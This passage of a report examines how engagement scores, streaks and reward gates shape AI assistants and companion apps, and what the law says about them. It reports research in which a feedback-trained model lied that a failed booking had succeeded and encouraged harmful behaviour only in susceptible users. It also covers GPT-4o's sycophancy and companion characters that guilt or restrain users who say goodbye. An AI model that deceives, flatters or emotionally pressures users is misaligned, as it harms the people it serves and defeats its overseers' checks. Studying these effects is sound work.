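| No gate | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Faking more than doubles false admissions, but it also cuts false exclusions from 200 to 40, because people who would benefit from the plan fake points too. The AI judge keeps out most of the fakers, but it also keeps out most of the people the gate should have admitted in the first place.

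The best arrangement depends on how bad each error is. With these numbers, having no gate does the least harm once a false exclusion is more than one and a half times as bad as a false admission. That is probably true of an automatic weekly plan, which costs the company little to produce and which an uninterested user can ignore. It may not be true of an hour with a human coach, since each false admission could take the hour from someone who needed it.

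A real company would not know all the numbers in this table, because it can ask only people who have the plan whether it helped. It could estimate how many people the gate wrongly shuts out by opening the plan to a random sample of users below 100 points.

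## What happens when engagement scores choose or train the AI model?

When a company uses an engagement score to choose or train its AI model, the process favours any reply that raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone. The company can compare several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. It can also use the score as a reward in training, which makes the model more likely to write high-scoring replies. Either way, everyone who uses the product gets the resulting model, including people who never see points or streaks.

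### Choosing a model before anyone has used it

Companies usually choose between versions of an assistant with A/B tests. At Meta, a test of this kind takes seven days to give a result, and teams have more versions than they can test. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe how the company predicts the results beforehand:

1. The researchers train a classifier on past conversations. It reads a conversation and the assistant's latest reply, and estimates how likely the user is to start a new session within six hours of the end of this one.
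2. Each new version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 cases, which come from real conversations cut off at a user's message. To find good places to cut, another AI model looks for messages where a better reply would make a real difference, such as an ambiguous request rather than a greeting.
3. The classifier scores the replies. The system then subtracts the average score of a control version from that of the new one.
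4. A formula fitted to earlier experiments turns the difference into a predicted change in engagement. It is a weighted sum of four features, one of which records whether the new version is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier compared with the control.
5. The system resamples the cases 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the resulting predictions are all above zero or all below it, the system calls a rise or a fall. Otherwise it makes no call.

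Meta uses the predictions to decide which versions to A/B test and which standing instructions to give the assistant. It still decides what to release through human review and A/B tests.

To test the system, the researchers froze it and checked its judgments against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Of these comparisons, 68 showed a statistically significant change in engagement.

| | Classifier score alone | Full system |
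|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct calls | 24 | 58 |
| Calls in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Calls where the experiment found no significant change | 17 | 17 |
| Precision (share of calls that were correct) | 33.3% | 77.3% |
| Recall (share of the 68 changes that it caught) | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (calls made + significant changes) = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 0.811

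A system can't get a high F1 just by being cautious. If it made a single call and got it right, its precision would be 100%, but its F1 would be 2 / (1 + 68), or about 3%.

Most of the improvement comes from 35 comparisons between versions from different capability tiers. In these, the classifier alone got the direction wrong in 31 of its 32 calls, for an F1 of 3.0%. The full system, which takes the tier into account, reached 97.1%. In the other 78 comparisons, neither got the direction wrong in any call, and the full system's higher F1 (66.7% against 63.0%) could be due to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Meta mostly uses the system to compare versions from the same tier.

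The reversed calls are surprising because the classifier and the experiments both measure engagement. Versions whose replies the classifier rated as more likely to bring people back within six hours got less engagement over a week. The classifier may be inaccurate on replies from models unlike those in its training data, or replies that bring people back the same day may put them off later. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

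It also can't show whether users benefit. Li and colleagues state that "the optimization target is not user welfare", and that a quick return may mean the assistant was useful or that it wasn't. A man who asks how to descale his coffee machine and gets the right answer may not come back that day. If the answer is wrong, he may return within the hour, and the classifier would then learn to rate the wrong answer as more engaging.

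Three links connect a reply to user benefit, and the researchers tested only the middle one directly:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Better replies, by the classifier's standard, bring users back within six hours | A pattern in past conversations, which the researchers did not validate separately |
| The system's predictions match engagement over seven days | Good agreement on direction in the 113 comparisons |
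| More engagement over seven days means more benefit | None |

Without the last link, the score is a surrogate endpoint that nobody has checked against the outcome.

The system also predicted engagement with an F1 of 72.4% on a different set of comparisons, while the best of five other automatic evaluators used at Meta scored 46.7%. Some of those evaluators are AI judges. If any of them grade reply quality, they may sometimes be right to prefer a version that gets less engagement, but this comparison would count that as an error.

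Choosing a model by its engagement score can have a sizeable effect, even if no model is trained on the score. Under the same assumptions as in the gate example, the highest-scoring of ten versions scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, and its expected benefit is 1.54 × *r*, where *r* is now the correlation between score and benefit across versions. Users gain about 0.25 standard deviations if *r* is 0.16 and lose the same amount if *r* is −0.16, although engagement rises equally in both cases.

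### Picking the reply that keeps people talking

Millions of people a day use Chai's app to talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) state that they aim to make these chatbots more engaging.

Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers used data on user behaviour instead. They labelled a reply engaging if the user continued the conversation after it, and not engaging if the user stopped. They then trained a small language model to predict the label. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the user received the one with the highest predicted engagement.

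Only the model that picked the replies was trained on users' behaviour. The chatbot did not change, although this work is often described as training a chatbot for engagement. Irvine and colleagues saw the selection model as a first step and planned to train the chatbot on the same data later.

Conversations became up to 70% longer. In a 30-day experiment with new users, the researchers compared three labels, each against a chatbot without the reply-picking model:

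| What the model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether people would continue a conversation increased conversation length the most and retention the least. Predicting whether they would accept the reply raised retention twice as much but barely lengthened conversations. The retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 points either way. A company that optimises for long conversations may therefore not be choosing the replies that people come back for.

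Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement is the right goal for a social chatbot because its purpose is to entertain. This defence is reasonable for the fictional characters but weaker for the "friends" and "mentors". The experiments did not measure users' mood, loneliness or anything else about their lives.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Using engagement or approval as a training reward changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely.

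In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings have a similar weakness to usage counts, because they capture a person's reaction in the moment and not what happens after the person follows the advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company reports no experiment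 that isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the problem they caused.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update either. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive user response.

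Those A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just used as a reward. If training teaches a model to win approval, an approval rating is a poor test of whether something went wrong, so a useful check has to measure something that the training did not reward.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It later said it would test for sycophancy and block releases over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

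### Harm to a few users can hide in a good average

People noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because the model flattered almost everyone. A model that behaved badly only with people who rewarded it for doing so would be much harder to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce such a model.

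The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. After each round, they trained it to write more replies like the ones users had liked most and fewer like the ones they had liked least. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, where users wanted approval for things like taking drugs, it learned to encourage them.

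All the simulated users in these first experiments rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy task with only 2% of users doing so. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. That combination earns the highest reward because each group gets the replies it rates well. Other cues about the user also worked, so the effect did not depend on labelling anyone gullible.

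In an app with 10,000 users, 2% is 200 people. The average rating would go up, and a reviewer who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from those 200. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained on 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, though, the trained model then stopped lying about the booking and started to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

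Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so their results show what this kind of training can do, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes the simulation more relevant, because a small minority of real users would plausibly reward harmful replies.

Research with real people supports parts of this account. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research suggesting that sycophantic AI can make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Neither line of research tested whether a model singles out susceptible users, so the evidence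 for targeting still comes from simulations.

### What do companies say they optimise?

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. The same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

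OpenAI also has a public document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the Spec includes a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This still allows time on site that benefits users, so the commitment's value depends on how well OpenAI can distinguish beneficial time from the rest.

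In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI's new Model Spec also addresses the gap between what people want now and what they would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but it should not treat its guess about their later view as their decision. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

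Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether practice matches these statements. In March, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The company said much the same about the October version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

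OpenAI has published a set of tests on which its newer models follow the Spec more closely than its older ones. These tests cover what a model writes, so they can reveal flattery, but not which measure was decisive when the company chose between two versions. The Spec deliberately leaves out the details of training. Meta's researchers, by contrast, report using measures of engagement to pick versions for testing.

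### Does retention reward usefulness?

OpenAI tracks return visits because it believes they show that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back to. If the product really helps people, they will also keep subscribing, so the company's interests match those of its users.

This argument has some merit. A chatbot that drags out its answers may get more messages today but lose the user to a rival by next month. Chai's experiment also suggests that people return more for replies they find acceptable than for replies that prolong a conversation. Over a month, people also have time to discover that advice was bad, which they can't do in the moment they press thumbs-up.

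Retention is most convincing as a sign of usefulness when people have a recurring task whose result they can check, such as fixing a spreadsheet. It is less convincing when success ends the need for the product, as it did for Dana, who recovered after six sessions. OpenAI says that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and the same can be true of fewer visits.

People also return to products whose harms they don't notice. This may have happened to the French adults who enjoyed their daily AI conversations while growing lonelier. Or people may stay because leaving is inconvenient. An assistant that remembers two years of conversations is hard to replace, even when a rival gives better answers.

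Social media companies have already tried a similar change. Denton and colleagues describe how designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, first optimised for clicks, views and likes. When these measures turned out to diverge from users' longer-term interests, many platforms switched to measures such as long-term retention. The new measures often failed to reduce problems such as addiction and weaker relationships, and sometimes made them worse.

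### Harms too slow for a seven-day test

Denton and colleagues at Google use the term "alignment myopia" for training AI on what people prefer in the moment while neglecting the effects of months or years of use. They list harms that may develop slowly, affecting people's thinking, relationships, emotional well-being and sense of control over their lives. In one example, a year-long study of cancer specialists found that early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise.

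A short experiment would be unlikely to detect such a loss. If a doctor's unaided accuracy fell by 1% of its current level each month, it would be about 0.2% lower after a week and 11% lower after a year. During that first week, the doctor would also get more done and would probably rate the assistant highly.

Running the A/B test for longer may not reveal the harm, because these tests usually compare a new version of an assistant with an old one. If both versions erode the doctor's skill at the same rate, the test will show no difference even after a year. Detecting the harm requires comparing users with people who use AI less or not at all.

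Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, offers an explanation of why optimising for behaviour tends to go wrong. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises and the goals that behaviour is supposed to reflect. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person than considered judgments, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained on behaviour learns more about them.

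The system's choices then influence what people do next, which becomes new training data. Lerman illustrates this feedback loop with MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated and downloaded songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, the first few downloads had a lasting influence. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, different songs became popular in otherwise identical groups, and quality predicted popularity poorly.

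Something similar could happen with AI assistants. A company might use a return classifier to help choose a model, then retrain the classifier on conversations with that model. The new data will then come mostly from people who liked the model enough to stay, and people who wanted something else and left will have little influence on the next version. This can happen without anyone intending it, and engagement may rise at every step.

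Neither paper measures how much harm engagement optimisation causes. Lerman writes mainly about social media and acknowledges that its causal effect on mental health is still debated. Denton and colleagues review other people's studies and say that how companies train models is only one of several causes of the harms they describe. They add that studies that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale, and that changes in someone's life are hard to trace to a particular behaviour of a model. The results also usually arrive after the company has finished developing the model, too late to affect its training.

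## When is a gamified score manipulative, and what does the law forbid?

A score can harm people without manipulating them. A product team may add a streak in good faith, see visits rise and never find out that its users are no better off. Whether the streak is manipulative depends on how it gets people to come back and how one defines manipulation.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's own decision-making, usually by exploiting a weakness in it. Persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, but in both cases they know what the other side is doing, whereas a manipulated person does not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts less weight on secrecy and considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity to stop and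 think.

App designers and regulators talk more often about dark patterns than about manipulation. Rauh and colleagues audited five companion apps using a definition by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, which covers any interface that alters people's choices or information to benefit the designer "at the expense of the user's welfare". An interface can meet this definition even if the designer did not intend that effect and the user understands what it is doing. Unlike a charge of manipulation, which depends mostly on what users understand, a charge of using dark patterns therefore depends mostly on how the design harms them.

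### Four designs

Ben knows he'll skip check-ins with his AI coach when he is tired, so he turns on a streak to discourage himself. Economists call this a commitment device, a way for people to hold themselves to a plan. The coach hides nothing from Ben, and he chose the streak deliberately. It also isn't a dark pattern as long as the check-ins help him. Suppose they stop helping in the fourth month, but he still taps the button every night at ten to midnight. The company gains a daily visit and Ben loses a little time, so the streak now fits Mathur and colleagues' definition of a dark pattern, even though the interface hasn't changed.

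Now suppose the coach offers to repair a broken streak for $3. Ben can see the price and refuse, but if he first sees the offer on the night he loses a 200-day streak, he built that streak without knowing that the company would charge him to keep it. Forgiving a missed day may help him, since some people give up altogether after one slip, but a free repair would help in the same way. The fee lets the company profit when he misses a day. If it moved the daily deadline from 3 a.m. to midnight, more streaks would break and it would sell more repairs.

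Rewards at unpredictable intervals work like a slot machine. Suppose one companion app gives a coin for every tenth message, while another gives each message a one in ten chance of a coin. Both average one coin per ten messages. With the fixed reward, a user who has just received a coin knows that the next nine messages will earn nothing, so this is a natural place to stop. With the random reward, the next message always has the same 10% chance, so no moment is better for stopping than any other. Publishing the odds would end the secrecy, but users might still feel drawn to continue, since many gamblers know the odds too. Sunstein's account would cover an app that publishes its odds, even when a definition based on hidden influence does not.

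Withholding affection until the user reaches a level is harder to judge. If the leaked settings for Grok's companion Ani are genuine, the romance meter changed how warmly she spoke without any visible lock, and a user could easily take the change as her response to him. A design that works only while users don't think about how it works is manipulative on either account. The harm to users varies more. A man who enjoys the levels as a game may lose nothing, but a lonely woman who came for comfort has to spend longer talking to earn what the app could have given her at once.

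Researchers who study dark patterns also disagree about gates. In the companion app audit, the annotators recorded 89 dark patterns that didn't fit the standard categories and disagreed about 11 of them, or 12%, compared with their average disagreement rate of 6%. The disputed designs included level gates, some advertisements and rewards for inviting friends. The annotators differed over when a common design becomes a dark pattern. The rate was high partly because they sometimes placed designs they were unsure about outside the standard categories.

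Still, a definition based on welfare makes such disagreements likely, because two people can agree on how a level gate works but disagree about whether it leaves the user worse off.

### When the score becomes the goal

Suppose Fay starts learning Polish to talk to her grandmother in Poland. A year later she has a 365-day streak, but she does the shortest lesson every night and hasn't phoned her grandmother since spring. The app showed her the rules, and she is proud of the streak.

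The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process he calls value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to think in terms of that version instead. One of his examples is people who start wearing a step tracker for their health and end up pursuing the step count.

Value capture differs from gaming the system. Carl, who taps the check-in button to reach 100 points, knows that his taps are worthless and wants only what they unlock. Fay is sincere, which makes her problem harder to detect. If the company asks whether she is glad she spent the time, she will say yes, because she judges the year by her streak, and by that standard it went very well. Value capture can therefore distort a user's later judgment as well as the usage figures. A test of her Polish would reveal the problem,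 and so might showing Fay the reasons for learning that she wrote down on her first day.

Nguyen doesn't object to points in games, where a player adopts a goal for an evening, enjoys the struggle and drops the goal when the game ends. A streak has no set end, so people have no similar point at which to step back. The 100-day coding challenges on GitHub were closer to games because they had a fixed end.

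People's goals can also change for good reasons. Fay may have found that she likes a quiet half hour with a language more than she ever liked phoning her grandmother. Nguyen's idea gives the company a reason to ask her, but the company can't infer her answer from it or from the GitHub data, which don't show whether people had come to value the count for its own sake.

### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

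A companion app can also pressure users through what its character says. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. The company can tell from a farewell that the user is about to leave, and it still has time to respond.

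The researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Later experiments tested five of the tactics on people.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds people stayed afterwards | Messages they sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
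|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the character ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
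| Restrains the user ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Five of the six apps gave manipulative replies: PolyBuzz to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. These five average 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none, which brings the average for all six down to 31%.

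De Freitas and colleagues attribute the contrast with Flourish to the apps' different purposes. This is plausible, but one wellness app is a small comparison group. Chai, whose researchers had openly built a system to pick the replies most likely to keep people talking, had the lowest rate among the other five. On most of these apps, users talk to a wide range of characters, and a clingy reply may come from the character's personality or from dramatic fiction in the model's training data. The audit recorded what users encountered and cannot show whether anyone at the company decided on it, but Mathur and colleagues' definition does not depend on such a decision.

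The figures for time and messages come from an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. They then sent a farewell and were randomly assigned either a neutral reply or a reply using one of the five tactics. Every tactic made people stay longer and write more. The most effective one, hinting at something the user would miss, added about three messages and 80 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues report the largest increase as 14-fold, a ratio that is high because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing.

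Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which suggests that people pushed back in short bursts. Participants also reported guilt, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, but it did not explain any of the extra engagement in the experiment. The researchers had partly expected this, since people may not feel guilty about leaving a character they met 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has talked to the same companion for two years might feel guilty about leaving it.

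The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user wrote back after the manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one reassured a character that said it feared being alone before saying goodbye. When the character grabbed the user by the arm, a third of users reacted with hostility or discomfort ("Are you threatening me?"). A coach that awards one point per message would award a point for that reply, even though the user was trying to get away.

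The researchers told participants when their time was up and gave them three farewells to choose from. People who have their own reason to leave might be harder to keep in the conversation. In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, the hint worked just as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance.

Companies might drop such tactics if they drove users away. To test whether they do, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other adults a short exchange with a fictional app and asked whether they would stop using it. Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more likely to say they would quit, but the hint did not, even though it had kept people longest. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep using the hint. People did rate all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Because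 they were reacting to an imagined app, real cancellations could differ.

The definitions help explain why the hint caused the least anger. When a character says "you're not going", the pressure is obvious, and people who notice pressure can resist or resent it. The hint looks like ordinary conversation, so it is the clearer case of manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition.

An app can put this kind of pressure on people without having levels. When Rauh and colleagues told the companions in their audit that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi, which has no levels, gave one of the most emotional replies. Its character begged the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply.

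### The case for a helpful push

Designers can fairly reply that people often want help to persist. Learning a language takes years, and there is something easier to do almost every evening. A streak may keep a learner practicing through the dull months. People also choose to put pressure on their future selves when they have the option, as participants in the screen-time experiment did by setting limits on their own phones.

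Some commitment devices work. Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which customers would lose their money if they failed a urine test after six months. Only 11% of smokers accepted, but the offer raised the share of people who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer affected only those who accepted, it helped about 27% of them to quit (3 divided by 11).

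The smokers knew the rules and chose the account before they had anything to lose in it. The test measured what they wanted to achieve, and the arrangement was temporary. Forfeited money went to charity, so the bank had no reason to want customers to fail.

Few streaks meet all these conditions, but the coach's could come close. The company could leave the streak off until Ben turns it on, let him choose his rest days and an end date, and restore the streak for free if he misses a day. It would also have to show that check-ins help, because persistence is worthwhile only if the activity does people some good.

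The defence works better for learning and exercise apps than for companion apps, because many people set out to speak Spanish or walk more, but few set out to spend more time with a companion such as Ani. A relationship level could still help someone who is practising conversation before meeting people, but then the app should award points for meeting them.

### California's lost clause on rewards

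California came close to regulating rewards directly in SB 243, its companion chatbot law. An early version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

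The wording on unpredictable rewards would not have covered the coach's gate, which opens at a known 100 points, but it might have covered Paradot's unexplained level-ups. The wording on engagement was much broader and would have covered almost any streak in a companion app, and perhaps also a reminder to finish a breathing exercise.

In July 2025, California's SB 243 still targeted engagement-maximising strategies "that manipulate users emotionally", according to a legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, omits that clause and has no rule on rewards or engagement. Late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and some video game chatbots. The bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later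 analysis for the California Legislature.

SB 243 mainly requires companies to tell users they are talking to a chatbot if they could mistake it for a person, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. This reminder doesn't prevent the company from giving teenagers a daily reward for coming back.

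California added to these rules in September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill. Another law, AB 1709, requires social media companies either to stop offering under-16s "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, or to keep under-16s off the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law defines "addictive" so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s.

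### Oregon and Washington

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is the law that comes closest to naming a level gate. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations" to reinforce behaviour or maximise their time with it. This applies whether the rewards come "on a variable schedule or otherwise", so a gate with a fixed, published threshold can also count. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

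The restriction applies only if the company knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is a minor. The product must also remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustain a personal dialogue. Software used solely for education or productivity is exempt, so a language app's streak would normally not be covered. Purpose also matters, so a company might argue that its levels exist to introduce features gradually. It might also argue that the law restricts what the companion delivers, whereas the app awards the levels. Courts have yet to rule on either argument. People who suffer a loss or injury can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

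Oregon's law also forbids an AI companion from simulating distress, loneliness or abandonment, or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete the account. That covers "I exist solely for you" but probably not "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which is more likely to arouse curiosity than guilt. In the experiment, the second message kept people in the conversation longest.

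Washington's law takes effect on the same day and covers a wider range of conduct. In *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Washington State Legislature finds that companion chatbots may lead to emotional dependency in minors. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the law's ban on "manipulative engagement techniques", meaning those that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Examples include excessive praise and discouraging users from taking breaks, according to *The Rest of the West* by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum. The group warns that the law doesn't define terms such as "excessive praise", so companies may struggle to tell what is allowed.

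Washington also restricts asking minors for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", in the words of a law firm's summary quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*. A clear example would be a character who tells a 15-year-old that they will drift apart unless she buys the next level. A level she reaches just by talking is less clear, but it could fall under the general ban if it prolongs an emotional relationship.

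*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026, with a twelfth, Hawaii, likely to join them. It describes all 12 laws as restricting certain manipulative engagement with minors, but the text of California's SB 243 contains no such restriction. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska extend beyond companion chatbots to any publicly accessible AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, which could include an AI coach.

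### The European Union and China

The EU has used the Digital Services Act against a points programme. In April 2024, TikTok launched a rewards scheme in its TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had launched the scheme without assessing risks such as addiction, especially among children. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and later promised to withdraw it from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one. The Commission made that promise binding in August 2024.

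The Commission accepted this promise without deciding whether points for watching videos are unlawful in themselves. The duty to assess such risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so most companion apps are too small to be covered. The case suggests that a company with a product of that size should study the effects of a reward scheme before launching it.

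The EU's AI Act applies to companies of any size and protects adults as well as children. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game that uses AI to study children's behaviour and give them personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play.

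Rauh and colleagues ask whether the dark patterns in companion apps fall under this ban. The ban requires significant harm, which is hard to show for a level gate alone. An hour of wasted time would hardly qualify. A teenager's withdrawal from friends might, but someone would have to show that the app caused it. A meter like Grok's fits the Act's wording better than a simple count of messages, because the AI itself puts pressure on the user.

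The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products. Rauh and colleagues want it to extend the EU's list of unfair practices to generative AI, including companions. A list of banned practices could spare regulators having to prove harm in every case, but the Act is not yet law.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that address dependence more directly. They cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, companies may not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or induce addiction. They must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and must not obstruct people who want to leave an emotional companion. These protections cover adults too. The final wording can differ from the draft.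 "Design goal" also raises the same difficulty as "purpose" does in Oregon, since a company will rarely write down that it wants people to become addicted.

### Which gates would these rules reach?

The table applies the rules to two gates. In one, an adult must earn 100 points before the AI coach unlocks a weekly plan. In the other, a companion app's operator knows that a user is 15, and the character becomes more affectionate once she reaches level 5.

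| Rule | Adult's weekly plan | 15-year-old's companion |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | No, though she gets reminders to take a break |
| California SB 1119 | Its time limits are for minors | Limits the time she can spend on reaching the level |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | No | Probably, if the levels are meant to reinforce use |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | No | Probably, if they prolong an emotional relationship |
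| EU AI Act | Very unlikely | Possibly, if significant harm is likely |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Unlikely | Probably, if the levels are designed to create dependence |

These rules aim to stop companies from holding on to people, especially children. They do much less for an adult like Ben, whose coach withholds something useful until he has used the coach enough.

Consumer law may also cover what the company says about the coach's points. In 2016, the makers of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency alleged that they had claimed without adequate evidence that the games would improve performance at work and school and delay cognitive decline. A company can probably give Ben 60 points without breaking any law, but if it advertises those points as proof that his anxiety has improved, it needs evidence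 from outside the score.

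## How can benefit be measured more directly?

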